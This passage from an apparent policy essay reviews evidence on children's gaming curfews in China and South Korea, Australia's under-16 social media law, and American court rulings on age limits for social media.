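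*No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023) tested the 2019 rule with records from Unity, whose software many developers use to build games. The records covered 7 billion hours of play on about 2.4 billion accounts in the 11 weeks before the rule and the 11 weeks after. The study counted an account as a heavy player in any week when the account logged more than four hours a day on six days.

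Heavy play rose slightly, from 0.77% of accounts in a typical week to 0.88%, and average play rose from 1.64 hours a week to 1.76. The rise in heavy play was far below the threshold the researchers had set in advance for a meaningful change, and no larger than the rises in Russia, Belgium and several other countries over the same weeks. They concluded that the rule had neither reduced heavy play nor backfired. When they repeated the comparison for the stricter 2021 rule, they again found no fall.

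Unity's records do not include players' ages. Tencent, one of China's largest games companies, said that minors accounted for only 6.4% of playing time on its Chinese games in September 2020. If the share in Unity's records was similar, halving children's play would have lowered the total by about 3%, and the 7% rise in average play would have hidden it. Zendle and colleagues acknowledge the problem but still think the most plausible explanation is that the policy was ineffective. Their data show that the rule failed to reduce heavy play across these games as a whole, but they are weak evidence about children.

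Surveys of children give a more favourable picture. Zhou, Liao and colleagues (2025) reported in *High compliance and reduced online gaming time among Chinese adolescents* that average gaming among 2,715 children fell from 60 minutes a day to 44 after the 2021 rule, and that 93.6% complied. These results are hard to reconcile, because 44 minutes a day is about five hours a week and the rule allows only three. Some of that time may have been offline play, which the rule does not restrict, but some children may also have been breaking the rule without admitting it.

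Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of online game policy on smartphone game play time*, followed 459 rural adolescents for a year from September 2021. Those who scored as addicted to their smartphones at the start cut their gaming from 3.5 hours a week to 2.6, and the others from 2.7 to 2.4. The addicted group's addiction scores also fell sharply. The fall in playing time suggests the policy had some effect, but it may not have caused all of the fall, because the study had no comparison group outside the policy and people with unusually high scores tend to score lower the next time anyway.

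The best evidence on workarounds comes from a December 2021 survey of 430 adolescents who had played at least two hours a day before the new rule. Zhou, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Compliance and alternative behaviors of heavy gamers in adolescents*, found that 14% used a family member's identity to keep playing and 3% rented somebody else's account. Another 23% turned to games the rule did not restrict. Yang and colleagues add that some children get relatives to pass the facial recognition check for them.

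Leon Xiao, a games regulation researcher and one of Zendle's co-authors, argued that the results may not apply to other children. The 2019 rule already limited children to an hour and a half on most days, so anyone playing for two hours was probably breaking it. Xiao (2024) called the children in the sample "counterplayers" in *Mainland China's 2021 restrictions on under-18s' video game time*. His criticism makes the 2019 rule look weaker, because these children were probably breaking it, and the 2021 rule look stronger, because about 85% of them said they obeyed it.

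Loopholes in the 2019 rule may explain why. Zendle and colleagues suggest that large companies such as Tencent could check players' ages, while thousands of small developers probably could not, and Unity's records come mainly from small developers. Children could have moved from large companies' games to those of small developers. They could also have borrowed adults' existing accounts, which would explain why new installations did not rise after the rule began.

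### Telling habit from evasion

If habit is the main obstacle to a curfew and children cannot get around it, the curfew should become easier to live with as the old habit weakens. If children learn to evade it or move to something it does not cover, its effect should fade. South Korea's curfew had a small effect that disappeared within three years, which suggests that children were evading it and moving to mobile games.

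The 16- to 18-year-olds in the Korean comparison, surveyed in 2015, had been 12 to 14 when the curfew began, so they had lived under it too. If it had given them lasting habits of playing less, the comparison would have understated the curfew's effect. The American estimates suggest that such habits fade within months, so this probably explains little of the result.

China offers better evidence that habit matters. In the 2024 study by Zhou and colleagues, the children who evaded the rule had previously played an average of 265 minutes a day, compared with 211 for the whole sample, and the link held after the researchers accounted for age, sex and where the children lived. The habit model predicts this, since heavier players lose more when a limit begins. But some children may just like games more, and would play longer and try harder to keep playing even if they had no habit. Separating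 habit from liking would take an experiment like the American one, which measures how much of a temporary change in use persists.

Even these heavy players mostly turned to other activities rather than evading the curfew. When they could not play, 59% watched short videos, 36% played sport and 32% slept. In the American experiment, self-imposed limits also shifted time to other apps, but the payments did not, perhaps because people trying to earn money watched their overall phone use. A curfew can therefore reduce gaming and still leave children on their phones for nearly as long.

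Children's gaming habits did not stop either government from passing a strict rule. In South Korea, those habits may have made the curfew harder to keep, but the law's exemption for mobile games weakened it more. If legislators had passed the 2005 bill, the curfew would have reached some children before they were used to playing at night, but many would still have moved to phones a few years later unless legislators had extended the law to mobile games. In China, an earlier limit might have left fewer heavy players with a reason to borrow a parent's identity, but children could still have done so. Parents who lend a child their identity act much like the American parents who helped their children join Facebook, and no curfew can work well without parents' cooperation.

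## How friends keep each other on a platform: Australia's minimum age of 16

The habit model behind the American phone experiment treats each person separately, but on social media a person's use also depends on her friends. The more of them still use a platform, the more she loses by leaving it. Australia's law against social media accounts for under-16s, in force since 10 December 2025, was meant to move a whole age group off the main platforms at once. Several research teams have surveyed Australian children since then, and their results are the best evidence so far on whether such a rule can fail because children's friends are already using the platforms.

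### Network effects and collective traps

A service has a *network effect* when it becomes more valuable to each user as more of the people they know use it. This protects a popular service from rivals and helps it keep even unhappy users, because anyone who wants to leave usually has to leave alone. In an essay on the Australian law, the economist Bursztyn and the legal scholar Sunstein describe a teenager who cuts back and becomes the only one missing from the group chat where her friends make plans.

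People in this position can end up in a *collective trap*, using a product they would prefer nobody had. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment that found such a trap among college students. The researchers asked more than 1,000 students to put a price on deactivating their TikTok or Instagram accounts for four weeks, and carried out some of the choices to give the students a reason to answer honestly.

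According to a 2023 working paper on the experiment, TikTok users wanted an average of $59 to leave if everyone else stayed, and Instagram users wanted $47. But TikTok users would have paid an average of $28, and Instagram users $10, to have the other participating students at their university leave along with them.

Suppose a campus without TikTok is worth $0 to a student. By these averages, being on TikTok with everyone else is worth −$28, and being the only one off it is worth −$87. Each student therefore stays, although all would be better off if they left together. Measuring only the payment a student would need to leave alone would suggest that TikTok made its users $59 better off.

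Users' views varied widely around these averages. The working paper estimated that 64% of active TikTok users and 48% of active Instagram users were worse off because the product existed, so about half of Instagram's users were not in a trap. Schoolchildren may be less dissatisfied still. In February 2026 Gallup surveyed nearly 2,000 Americans aged 12 to 18, each with a parent. *Why Bans Fail* (Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026), the first version of a paper on the Australian law, reports that 72.5% of the parents would prefer their child to live in a world without social media, but only 31.9% of the teenagers wanted that. Gallup asked about all social media and no money was at stake, so the two results are not directly comparable. Still, they suggest that a law to get every teenager off social media would give most parents what they want, against the wishes of most teenagers.

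A law could help people who feel trapped on a platform by getting everyone to leave at the same time, which no individual can do. Bursztyn and Sunstein describe this as an apparently strong argument for a ban, although they prefer other measures.

A ban on one service may also just move the group to another. Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, ran an experiment while the United States was considering a ban on TikTok. Participants valued other social apps more if everybody would lose TikTok than if only they would, presumably because they expected their friends to move to those apps too.

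### The threshold model

A person's *adherence threshold* is the share of peers who must stop using a platform before she will stop too. The sociologist Mark Granovetter published the standard model of such thresholds in 1978. It shows why people may keep following a rule or abandon it depending on how many follow it at the start.

In a hypothetical class of ten students, all under 16, each decides every week whether to stay off Instagram after seeing how many of the ten stayed off the week before. One student stays off whatever the others do. One needs to see three students off, two need six, three need seven, one needs nine and two need all ten. The average number needed is 6.5, counting the first student as zero.

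| Students off in week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

If a new law gets three of ten students off Instagram, only two of the ten are willing to stay off when three are off. One of those two needs at least three to be off, and goes back the following week because only two are. Adherence has fallen from 30% to 10%, although nobody has changed their mind about Instagram. If the law gets seven students off, seven are willing to stay off, and adherence stays at 70%. Six isn't enough, because only four are willing to stay off when six are off.

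In general, let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower. Adherence rises when F(x) is greater than x, falls when F(x) is smaller than x, and settles where they are equal. In the class, F(30%) is 20% and F(70%) is 70%.

### What the Australian law requires

Parliament passed the Online Safety Amendment (Social Media Minimum Age) Act on 29 November 2024, giving companies a year to prepare. Platforms must take reasonable steps to prevent Australians under 16 from having accounts, even if their parents give permission. eSafety, the regulator, named ten services that it thought the law covered: Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube. Messaging services such as WhatsApp and online games such as Roblox are exempt. Children can still watch whatever a platform shows to people who are not logged in.

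The Act lets companies choose their method of age assurance, but eSafety told them that relying on self-declared ages alone would not be enough. Unlike under COPPA, companies are therefore expected to find out how old their users are.

The maximum penalty for a company was at first A$49.5 million. Children and parents face no penalty, so a 14-year-old who keeps her account breaks no law, and she will leave only if the platform removes her or she decides to go. If the law had penalised children, more than half of Australia's 10- to 15-year-olds would have been offenders on its first day unless they had closed their accounts.

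### How far use fell

eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) reports the first results of a two-year evaluation that the regulator is running with Stanford University's Social Media Lab. In November and December 2025 it surveyed 4,121 children aged 10 to 16 and one parent of each. In March and April 2026 it returned to about a quarter of the families, including 803 children who were still under 16.

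| Children aged 10 to 15 | Before the law | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on any restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Had a YouTube account | 33.2% | 23.3% |
| Had a Snapchat account | 28.6% | 23.3% |
| Had a TikTok account | 28.2% | 21.7% |
| Had an Instagram account | 21.6% | 19.3% |
| Used any restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Agreed that most children their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
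| Agreed that children without it are missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |

Account ownership among children fell by about a fifth, but use fell much less. YouTube lost the most accounts, yet the share of children using it had no statistically significant fall, probably because they can watch without logging in. Among the ten restricted platforms, only Snapchat had a statistically significant fall in users, from 31.5% of children to 27.9%. People mainly use Snapchat to talk to their friends, which is hard to do without an account.

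Some children moved to other services, as the TikTok experiment would suggest. The share of children using Pinterest, which eSafety had not listed as restricted, rose from 16.6% to 21.8%. Children also used online games and messaging services more often, though the increase in messaging was evident only among girls. Girls used social media as often as before the law, while boys used it less often.

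The survey had no comparison group of children not covered by the law. The children were also a few months older by the second survey, and use usually rises with age, so the true effect may be slightly larger than the table shows. eSafety enforces the law it was evaluating, but it had outside academics review the work, and the results were hardly favorable to the law.

Barnes, Hall and colleagues followed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 16 over the same period for *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (2026), published in the medical journal BMJ. More than 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms after three months, mostly through their own accounts. Two-thirds of the account-holders had encountered an age check, most often a request to state their age or upload a selfie.

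Barnes and colleagues' main test compared adolescents just under 16 with those just over it. The two groups are almost the same age, so if use dropped suddenly below 16, the law would be the likely cause. They found no clear drop, but the test could easily have missed a moderate one because they had planned their sample to detect a gap of 45 percentage points in daily use. The comparison would also understate the law's effect if 16-year-olds used Instagram less because their younger friends had left.

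Judging by the raw figures, the law seems to have had some effect. Daily use of social media fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds while rising from 80% to 89% among 16-year-olds. The younger group's time on social media fell from about two and a half hours a day to two, according to Psychiatric News' *Despite Australia's Ban, Youth Still Use Social Media Daily*.

Later evidence is less encouraging. Stanciuc's *Social media ban* (2026) reports that teenagers' use of TikTok fell by one percentage point, according to data published in August. Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026) describes a survey of 136 Australians aged 14 and 15, taken in July and published in JAMA Pediatrics in December. Their daily use was similar to that of a different group surveyed in February 2024. Fifty-seven had lost an account, but 105 had kept or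 created at least one, so at least 26 of the 57 had kept another account or opened a new one.

### Leaving and coming back

The best test of the threshold model is *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans* (Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026), which draws on two surveys of Australian teenagers. The revised paper estimates that about 25% of 14- and 15-year-olds adhered to the ban four months after it began. The teenagers said that two out of three of their peers would have to adhere before they would. Two months later, adherence had fallen to about 5%.

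The first version of the paper calculates adherence by comparing 14- and 15-year-olds with Australians aged 16 to 18, whom the law does not cover. In the spring survey, 63.8% of the younger group had used a restricted platform in the past week, compared with 87.1% of the older group. If both groups would have had the same rate without the law, about 27% of the younger users had stopped. The revised estimate is slightly lower.

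The estimate depends on the comparison group. It would be 35% using American 14- and 15-year-olds, 97.5% of whom used these platforms, and about 21% using Australian 16-year-olds, who are closest in age. It is also based on only about 230 respondents in the restricted age group. But there was little sign that they were hiding their use. When the team used a random element to hide each person's answer, the measured rate of use was almost the same, at 64.5%.

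The second survey, in June, reached 792 teenagers, 423 of whom had taken part before. The share of 14- and 15-year-olds who had used a restricted platform in the past week had risen from 64% to 92%, according to *Social media*, a summary from the Max Planck Society, where one of the researchers works. Adherence to the minimum age also fell sharply among the 93 teenagers who, according to the summary, answered both surveys.

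The fall was probably smaller than these figures imply. If the team calculated June's adherence as it had in spring, the comparison group's use must have been about 98%, roughly 11 points higher than before. The ban does not cover that group and cannot easily explain the jump, so part of the increase may reflect who answered the second survey. eSafety and Barnes and colleagues also found more than 80% of children using the platforms in the spring, although eSafety asked about use over four weeks rather than one. Even after subtracting the 11 points, use among 14- and 15-year-olds rose by 17 points, so adherence very likely did fall.

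The threshold model had predicted this. In the first version, Bursztyn and colleagues used the teenagers' stated thresholds to estimate that adherence would settle at about 15%. Those who were adhering overestimated how many of their peers were doing the same, putting the figure at 45%. When the researchers asked what they would do if the figure were 33%, about 42% of them said they would go back. Removing 42% of the original 27% leaves roughly 15%.

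Adherence fell below that, so the model predicted the direction correctly but not the level. People may not know their own thresholds, and a 14-year-old's friends in class matter more to her than all Australians her age. In the spring survey, 80.9% of the teenagers with the most close friends on the platforms used the platforms themselves, compared with 36.5% of the rest. This doesn't prove that friends cause each other's use, because teenagers who like social media may choose friends who like it too.

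The teenagers' reports of returning are better evidence. By June, half had left at least one restricted platform and then returned, and 63% said more of their friends were using social media than a month earlier. Personal habit cannot explain this, because by the American estimates nearly all of that habit would have faded between December and April.

Social status also gave teenagers a reason to stay on the platforms despite the law. In the updated figures, 45% of teenagers thought those who had left were less popular, and 4% thought they were more popular. The teenagers who stayed had an average of 366 Instagram followers, compared with 201 for those who stopped, though people who stop using Instagram would probably have fewer followers anyway. The researchers contrast this with smoking, which Americans often gave up in connected groups, leaving the remaining smokers on the edge of their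 social circles.

The team recommends adding other measures to the ban, including tools that limit time on a platform and campaigns to change attitudes. In the first version, 72% of under-16s said they would prefer an app with time limits to an outright ban. Bursztyn runs a company that makes digital wellness tools, and Duckworth advises it. They disclose this and say the company had no role in the research. Their ties to the company are a reason for caution about the recommendation, but not about the survey figures.

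### Enforcement so far

As of October 2026, ten months after the law took effect, eSafety had not taken any platform to court. In March it said it had concerns about Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. According to The Express Tribune (2026), some platforms had invited children who had already declared an age under 16 to take a new age check, and some let children repeat a check until the result was over 16.

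Proving a breach is harder than finding children with accounts. eSafety's *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues* explains that the evidence must show that a platform has failed to put appropriate systems in place. Julie Inman Grant, the commissioner, said the reform was "unwinding 20 years of entrenched social media practices". Later, in eSafety's *Senate Estimates Opening Statement*, she explained to senators why there had been no fines. She said the regulator had no "fine-issuing button" and must prove systemic failures in court.

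In June the government announced that it would double the maximum penalty and let eSafety demand documents from platforms and their age-check suppliers, according to AdNews' *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban* (2026). The new maximum is A$109.2 million, and eSafety can also summon current and former employees, according to 凤凰网's *违反未成年社交媒体禁令，澳大利亚将起诉脸书等五大平台* (2026), a Chinese report of an interview that the communications minister, Anika Wells, gave to Bloomberg in October. Wells said she expected eSafety to take all five services to the Federal Court. The High Court heard challenges to the law itself in November and is considering them, according to ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026).

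The companies say they are complying and point to the accounts they have removed. Meta said in December that it had removed 1,536,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts in the first year, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026). The government's count of removed accounts across all platforms had passed five million by June.

These totals don't show how many children left. eSafety's earlier figures for 8- to 12-year-olds imply that Australia has about two million children aged 10 to 15. Just over half of them, or about a million, had accounts before the law, so platforms removed about five accounts for each child who had one. Many of these accounts must have been duplicates, disused, or among several that the same child held.

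### Weak enforcement or the pull of friends

Among the children in eSafety's survey who still had accounts, 50.2% said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 18.2% said it had estimated their age wrongly. Stanford Tech Impact and Policy Center's *Australia's Age Ban, Three Months In* emphasizes the 50.2% figure because it concerns the platforms rather than the children. Bursztyn and colleagues similarly found that about 60% of 14- and 15-year-olds had not had any accounts deleted.

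This evidence suggests that the law has hardly been tested. For most of these teenagers, adhering to the minimum age meant choosing to give up an account that still worked while their friends kept theirs, so it is surprising that even a quarter did.

But enforcement was weak partly because children were already using the platforms. In eSafety's survey, 37.1% of the children who still had accounts had listed their age as 16 or over. Platforms had accepted unchecked birthdates for years, so their records contained false ages. If they had checked ages from the start, they would have known whose accounts to close. Instead, in December 2025 they had to find the under-age users among all their existing users. Meta, for example, uses AI to scan posts, profiles and captions for clues such as birthday parties and school grades. Platforms could still have asked every Australian user to prove their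 age, but the false records made enforcement harder and more intrusive.

Established use also weakens enforcement after a platform acts. Three-quarters of the restricted teenagers in the spring survey thought it was easy or very easy to get round the rules. The usual methods were lying when prompted for their age, entering a false birthdate and borrowing a parent's or older sibling's account. Of those still on the platforms, 22% had a parent, sibling or other adult help them open a new account after losing one.

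In the threshold model, locking out a few students can lead their friends to leave too. Suppose platforms reliably locked out the four keenest students in the class of ten: the three who need to see nine or ten others off before they leave, and one of those who need seven. The student who doesn't mind being off alone brings the total to five, which is enough for the student who needs three. That makes six, so the two who need six leave. The total is then eight, and the last two follow, which gets all ten off the platform. If platforms lock out only the three keenest, the total stops at five.

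The effect also depends on which students the checks catch. If platforms instead locked out the four least keen, nobody else would follow, and adherence would stay at four. A check that honest or half-hearted children fail, but determined ones pass on the third attempt, therefore removes the children least likely to lead others to leave. The Australian checks seem to have worked roughly this way.

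A minimum age has to be enforced more strictly when children's friends use the platform, but this doesn't show that it is unenforceable. A law with poor checks might work for a product that children use alone, because each child it stopped would be a gain. On a platform full of friends, if the law stops only a few children, they are likely to get back on too.

The change in beliefs about peers gives some support to a more hopeful view. Inman Grant predicted on the law's first day, in eSafety's *Australia makes history with the social media minimum age*, that enforcement would "create normative change". Three months later, the share of children who thought most others their age used social media had fallen by 11 points, more than twice the fall in actual use. The share of parents who felt pressure to allow what other parents allowed fell from 22.6% to 17.3%. If people act on what they believe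 about others, these changes should eventually reduce use.

Children had heard for months that a ban was coming and may instead have overestimated how many others had obeyed it. By June, many children in the other survey had noticed their friends coming back. eSafety collected its six-month data in June and July, so its next report should show whether the change in beliefs lasted.

### Children who had not yet joined

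If it is easier to prevent a habit than to break one, the law should work best on the youngest children. Christopher Roth, one of Bursztyn's co-authors, thinks the ban came too late for today's teenagers but could still make a difference to children who grow up after it, though there is little evidence for this.

eSafety's survey included 336 children aged 10 to 12 and 467 aged 13 to 15. The fall in pressure to conform to other parents was clearer among parents of the younger group. This is promising, because the parents of an 11-year-old have more say over whether she joins than the parents of a 15-year-old have over whether she leaves. But parents of the younger group also became less aware of what their children were doing. Across all ages, the share of parents who did not know that their child had used social media in the past month rose from 23.3% to 33.3%, and the increase was evident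 only among parents of girls and of 10- to 12-year-olds. Some younger children may have begun to hide their use, or their parents may have assumed that the law had dealt with it.

Barnes and colleagues found no sign that younger adolescents responded more than older ones. Daily use among 12- and 13-year-olds was almost unchanged, at 51% before the law and 49% after, while it fell by nine points among 14- and 15-year-olds. Daily use was higher in the older group to begin with, so it had more room to fall, and three months is too short to see many children reach the age at which they would have joined. Many of the younger children with accounts had already got round the platforms' own minimum age of 13, so they already had habits of use.

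A fairer test would compare children of the same age before and after the law. The 10-year-olds eSafety surveyed in late 2025 will be 12 when it surveys them again in late 2027. If far fewer of them have accounts than 12-year-olds did in 2025, the law will probably have delayed the habit, unless something else has drawn children away from social media.

Older teenagers may still draw under-16s onto restricted platforms, because a limit set by birthday divides school classes. In the spring survey, 14-year-olds reported that about one in ten of their classmates was 16 or older, and 15-year-olds reported nearly four in ten. Use of restricted platforms was also higher among 15-year-olds (68%) than 14-year-olds (57%). Use rises with age where there is no ban, so this does not show that older classmates were responsible. But Bursztyn and colleagues suggest setting the limit by school year instead,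 so that a whole class would come under the same rule.

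## How courts treat media that children already use

Governments often have to defend age limits for social media in court, and American states mostly lost at first. By mid-2025 NetChoice, the platforms' trade group, had challenged at least eight state laws besides Georgia's, and judges had blocked nearly all of them, according to a ruling quoted in the Sixth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost* (2026). Since then, federal appeals courts have ruled for Florida, Ohio and Georgia.

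Most American teenagers were already on these platforms when the cases began, and both sides have used that fact. The companies argue that barring children from a place where everybody talks severely restricts speech. The states argue that children's heavy use is the harm they are trying to prevent.

### Levels of review

The First Amendment limits American governments' power to restrict speech, but judges allow some restrictions if the government can justify them. How strict a test they apply to that justification depends mostly on whether the law treats speech differently based on its subject or message. The Eleventh Circuit's *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Uthmeier* (2025), an early ruling on Florida's age limit, explains the two stricter tests, and the Ohio ruling covers the mildest.

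| Test | When it usually applies | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Rational basis | The law does not burden speech | The law is a reasonable way to pursue a legitimate aim |
| Intermediate scrutiny | The law burdens speech whatever its subject | The law serves an important aim unrelated to suppressing speech, and does not burden substantially more speech than necessary |
| Strict scrutiny | The law depends on the subject or message | The law serves a compelling aim in the least restrictive way |

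A state law that barred under-16s from watching videos about gambling would face strict scrutiny because it would depend on the videos' subject, and governments seldom pass that test. A law that instead barred autoplay on every video for under-16s would probably face intermediate scrutiny.

The number of people who use a medium is not a factor in any of the tests, but existing use matters indirectly when judges weigh how much speech a law restricts, how good the evidence of harm is, and whether legislatures have traditionally restricted that kind of material.

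### Sex, violence and tradition

Sam Ginsberg, who ran a luncheonette on Long Island, sold a 16-year-old boy two magazines with pictures of nude women. Adults could lawfully buy them, but New York prohibited selling them to anyone under 17. In *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), the Supreme Court upheld his conviction by six votes to three. It treated the magazines as obscene for children, and the First Amendment does not protect obscenity. New York therefore only had to show that its legislators could reasonably believe the magazines harmed children, although scientists had neither proved nor disproved that harm.

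California tried to extend this reasoning to violence with a 2005 law that banned shops from selling or renting certain violent video games to anyone under 18. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck it down by seven votes to two. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for five of the seven that the state's case would be stronger if the country had a long tradition of restricting children's access to violent material, "but there is none". He pointed to the violence in Grimm's fairy tales and in books that schools assign. He also listed earlier media blamed for corrupting the young, including cheap novels, films, radio dramas and comic books, and noted that campaigners had failed to persuade Congress to restrict comic books.

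The absence of early rules therefore counted against a later one. Because there was no tradition of restricting children's access to violent material, the Court would not treat violence as it had treated sex in Ginsberg's case, and California's law had to meet strict scrutiny. The law failed, partly because California admitted that it had no proof of a direct causal link between the games and harm to children.

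However, the Court was looking for a tradition of restricting violent stories in any medium, so a 1970s ban on violent arcade games would have added one recent law to a record that went back centuries. Some states had tried to restrict violent publications. New York, for example, had a nineteenth-century law against magazines devoted to stories of bloodshed and crime, but the Supreme Court struck it down in 1948 as too vague. The Court was therefore partly responsible for the lack of a tradition, since one can develop only if courts leave such laws standing.

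### Social media as a public square

Lester Packingham, a registered sex offender in North Carolina, posted on Facebook in 2010 to celebrate the dismissal of a traffic ticket. State law made it a crime for him to use any social network that allowed children to join. In *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), the Supreme Court threw out his conviction without dissent. The Court assumed the law was content-neutral but held that it still failed intermediate scrutiny because it kept him from far too much lawful speech.

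The justices relied on how widely people used social media. Justice Anthony Kennedy noted in his opinion that seven in ten American adults used a social network and that Facebook had 1.79 billion users. He compared social media to streets and parks, the traditional places for public debate. That comparison would have been much harder to make in 2005, when Facebook was still a site for students.

The ruling concerned an adult, and the Court added that states could pass narrower laws, for example to stop sex offenders from contacting children. Three justices agreed with the result but objected to the comparison with streets and parks, because they feared it would leave states little power to protect children online.

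In the Florida case, the Eleventh Circuit rejected the state's argument that an age limit only regulates contracts with minors. Quoting Packingham v. North Carolina, the judges reasoned that social media is among the most important places for exchanging views, so deciding who may have an account affects speech. The court therefore applied intermediate scrutiny and found, by two votes to one, that the law would probably pass.

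### An early law that failed and a late one that passed

The closest thing to a matched pair of cases concerns pornography. Congress acted early, passing a law in 1996 against sending indecent material to children online. The Supreme Court struck down its main provisions a year later in *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union*. In October 1998 Congress passed the Child Online Protection Act, in the same spending bill as COPPA. The new law, which never took effect, would have required commercial websites to keep material harmful to minors away from children, for instance by asking for a credit card. In 2004 the Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny and kept the law blocked by five votes to four, because filtering software on home computers seemed less restrictive.

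In 2023, Texas passed a similar law, which requires websites to check that visitors are adults if more than a third of the site's material is sexual and harmful to minors. The Supreme Court upheld the law six to three in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), applying intermediate scrutiny. The majority reasoned that because states may keep such material from children, adults have no right to avoid proving their age, and the check burdens their speech only incidentally.

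Teenagers' existing use of smartphones seems to have helped Texas. The majority contrasted the late 1990s, when most American homes had no internet access, with 2024, when 95% of teenagers had access to a smartphone, and a filter on the family computer does little to limit what they see on a phone.

Changes in the court's membership may not fully explain the different result. Eight of the nine justices had changed since 2004, but Clarence Thomas, the only one to take part in both cases, voted to keep the 1998 law blocked and then wrote the opinion upholding the Texas law. He reasoned that the earlier law banned publishing the material and allowed an age check only as a defence. That is a real legal difference, though it makes little practical difference to a website deciding whether to ask for identification. Age checks had also improved, so established use is not the only explanation.

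The Texas ruling gives only limited support to age limits for social media, because most of what children see there is speech that the First Amendment protects for children as well as adults.

### State age limits for social media

Florida's law bars platforms with certain features from giving accounts to children under 14, and requires a parent's consent at 14 and 15. Federal trial judge Mark Walker blocked it in June 2025. He applied intermediate scrutiny and called the restrictions "an extraordinarily blunt instrument", according to Bloomberg Government's *Florida’s Teen Social Media Ban Gets Blocked Temporarily*. MediaPost's *Florida Can Enforce Social Media Restrictions* quotes Walker's view that young people are "not mere people-in-waiting" and have speech rights of their own.

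In November 2025 the appeals court let Florida enforce the law while the case continued. On 14 October 2026 a different three-judge panel unanimously lifted Walker's order. Judge Kevin Newsom wrote that the law applied regardless of the topics people discuss on a platform and would be as likely to affect Truth Social as Instagram, according to The Straits Times' *Florida can enforce state law barring young kids from social media* (2026).

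Florida's law is unusual in covering a platform only if children already use it heavily. At least 10% of the under-16s who use it daily must spend an average of two hours a day or more on it. The judges who ruled for Florida in 2025 counted this threshold in the law's favour because it limited the law to platforms with "significant usage by children and young teens", as WUSF (2025), a Florida public radio station, reported. The dissenting judge, Robin Rosenbaum, called the law a categorical ban on children's speech on those platforms and objected that adults would have to prove their ages too.

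The law was easier to defend because it covers only apps on which many children already spend hours, but Florida therefore cannot apply it to a new app until they do.

The Sixth Circuit reversed a ruling that had blocked an Ohio law requiring a parent's consent before under-16s join a social network. The three judges disagreed widely, so the decision settles less than it appears to. Judge Eric Clay found that the law depended on content, because it exempted some news sites and covered sites according to whether their subjects, music or celebrities appealed to children. He therefore applied strict scrutiny and concluded that the law passed. Judge Alice Batchelder voted with him but gave no opinion on that point, holding instead that NetChoice, which challenged the law, had not shown how it would affect the full range of sites it covered. Judge Kevin Ritz would have struck the law down.

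Clay used the extent of children's use as evidence for the state. He noted that about 95% of teenagers use social media, that 13- to 16-year-olds in one survey averaged three and a half hours a day, and that six platforms earned an estimated $11 billion from advertising to American minors. He and Batchelder both held that NetChoice could not sue on behalf of the children. Clay reasoned that companies earning so much from children's attention might not represent their interests. He took the platforms' advertising income as a reason to distrust their arguments, whereas regulators in American television and in Britain had treated broadcasters' advertising income as a reason for caution.

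The evidence of harm in the Ohio case was better than California's evidence about video games, but it had gaps, and both sides had agreed not to gather more or call experts. The strongest evidence was a study of Facebook's gradual arrival at American colleges, which found a 9% rise in depression and a 12% rise in anxiety, but only among college students. According to the US Surgeon General's 2023 report, which Ohio relied on, most research had found only correlations. Masnick and Gellis, in *netchoice*, a collection of posts on the blog Techdirt, criticise Clay for overlooking that limitation and the report's finding that social media helps some teenagers. *Flawed Appellate Decision Upholding an Online Parental-Consent Mandate Merits Reversal* (Calvert, 2026) also argues that a higher court should overturn the ruling. The evidence probably should not have been enough for strict scrutiny,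 which is supposed to be very hard to pass, but it might well have been enough to uphold a law that did not depend on content.

Georgia won the day after Florida did, for reasons unrelated to children's habits. NetChoice had challenged the whole law instead of its effect on a particular company. To win such a case, a challenger must show that the law's unconstitutional uses are substantial compared with its legitimate ones. Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law* (2026) quotes the judges' complaint that NetChoice hadn't provided a full list of its members that the law covered. A company could still win with better evidence about its own service.

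States have not won every recent appeal. In August 2026, an appeals court revived NetChoice's attempt to block a Tennessee social media law that requires parental consent for all users under 18, according to MediaPost's *Tech Group Can Seek To Block Tennessee Social Media Law, Court Says* (2026).

### California's limits on features

California has concentrated on how platforms work. Its 2024 law restricts personalised feeds for minors, and in September 2025 a federal appeals court largely refused to block it. According to an account of the case, *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the judges applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld a requirement that children's accounts be private by default, but objected to a rule on showing children how many likes a post has.

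The court also held that NetChoice could not bring some of the claims on its members' behalf, so Meta, Google and TikTok filed their own suits that November, according to Daily Journal's *Social media giants relaunch fight against state's personalized feed ban* (2025). In its complaint, Meta (2025) used the sites' established use as an argument against the state, quoting California's statement in the text of the law that they are "an important tool for communication and information sharing".

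A year later the three companies sued again, over AB 1709, which from January 2027 will bar "addictive" features such as infinite scroll for under-16s. Lecher (2026), in *California’s new teen social media law challenged in court*, quotes Meta's claim that the law would make the state the "editor, curator, and controller of online speech". According to The Dispute Index's *Google, Meta and TikTok challenge California's under-16 feed and autoplay limits* (2026), TikTok argues that it would have to redesign its service for younger users. This argument appeals to established practice, but an inconvenient redesign is not in itself a restriction on speech.

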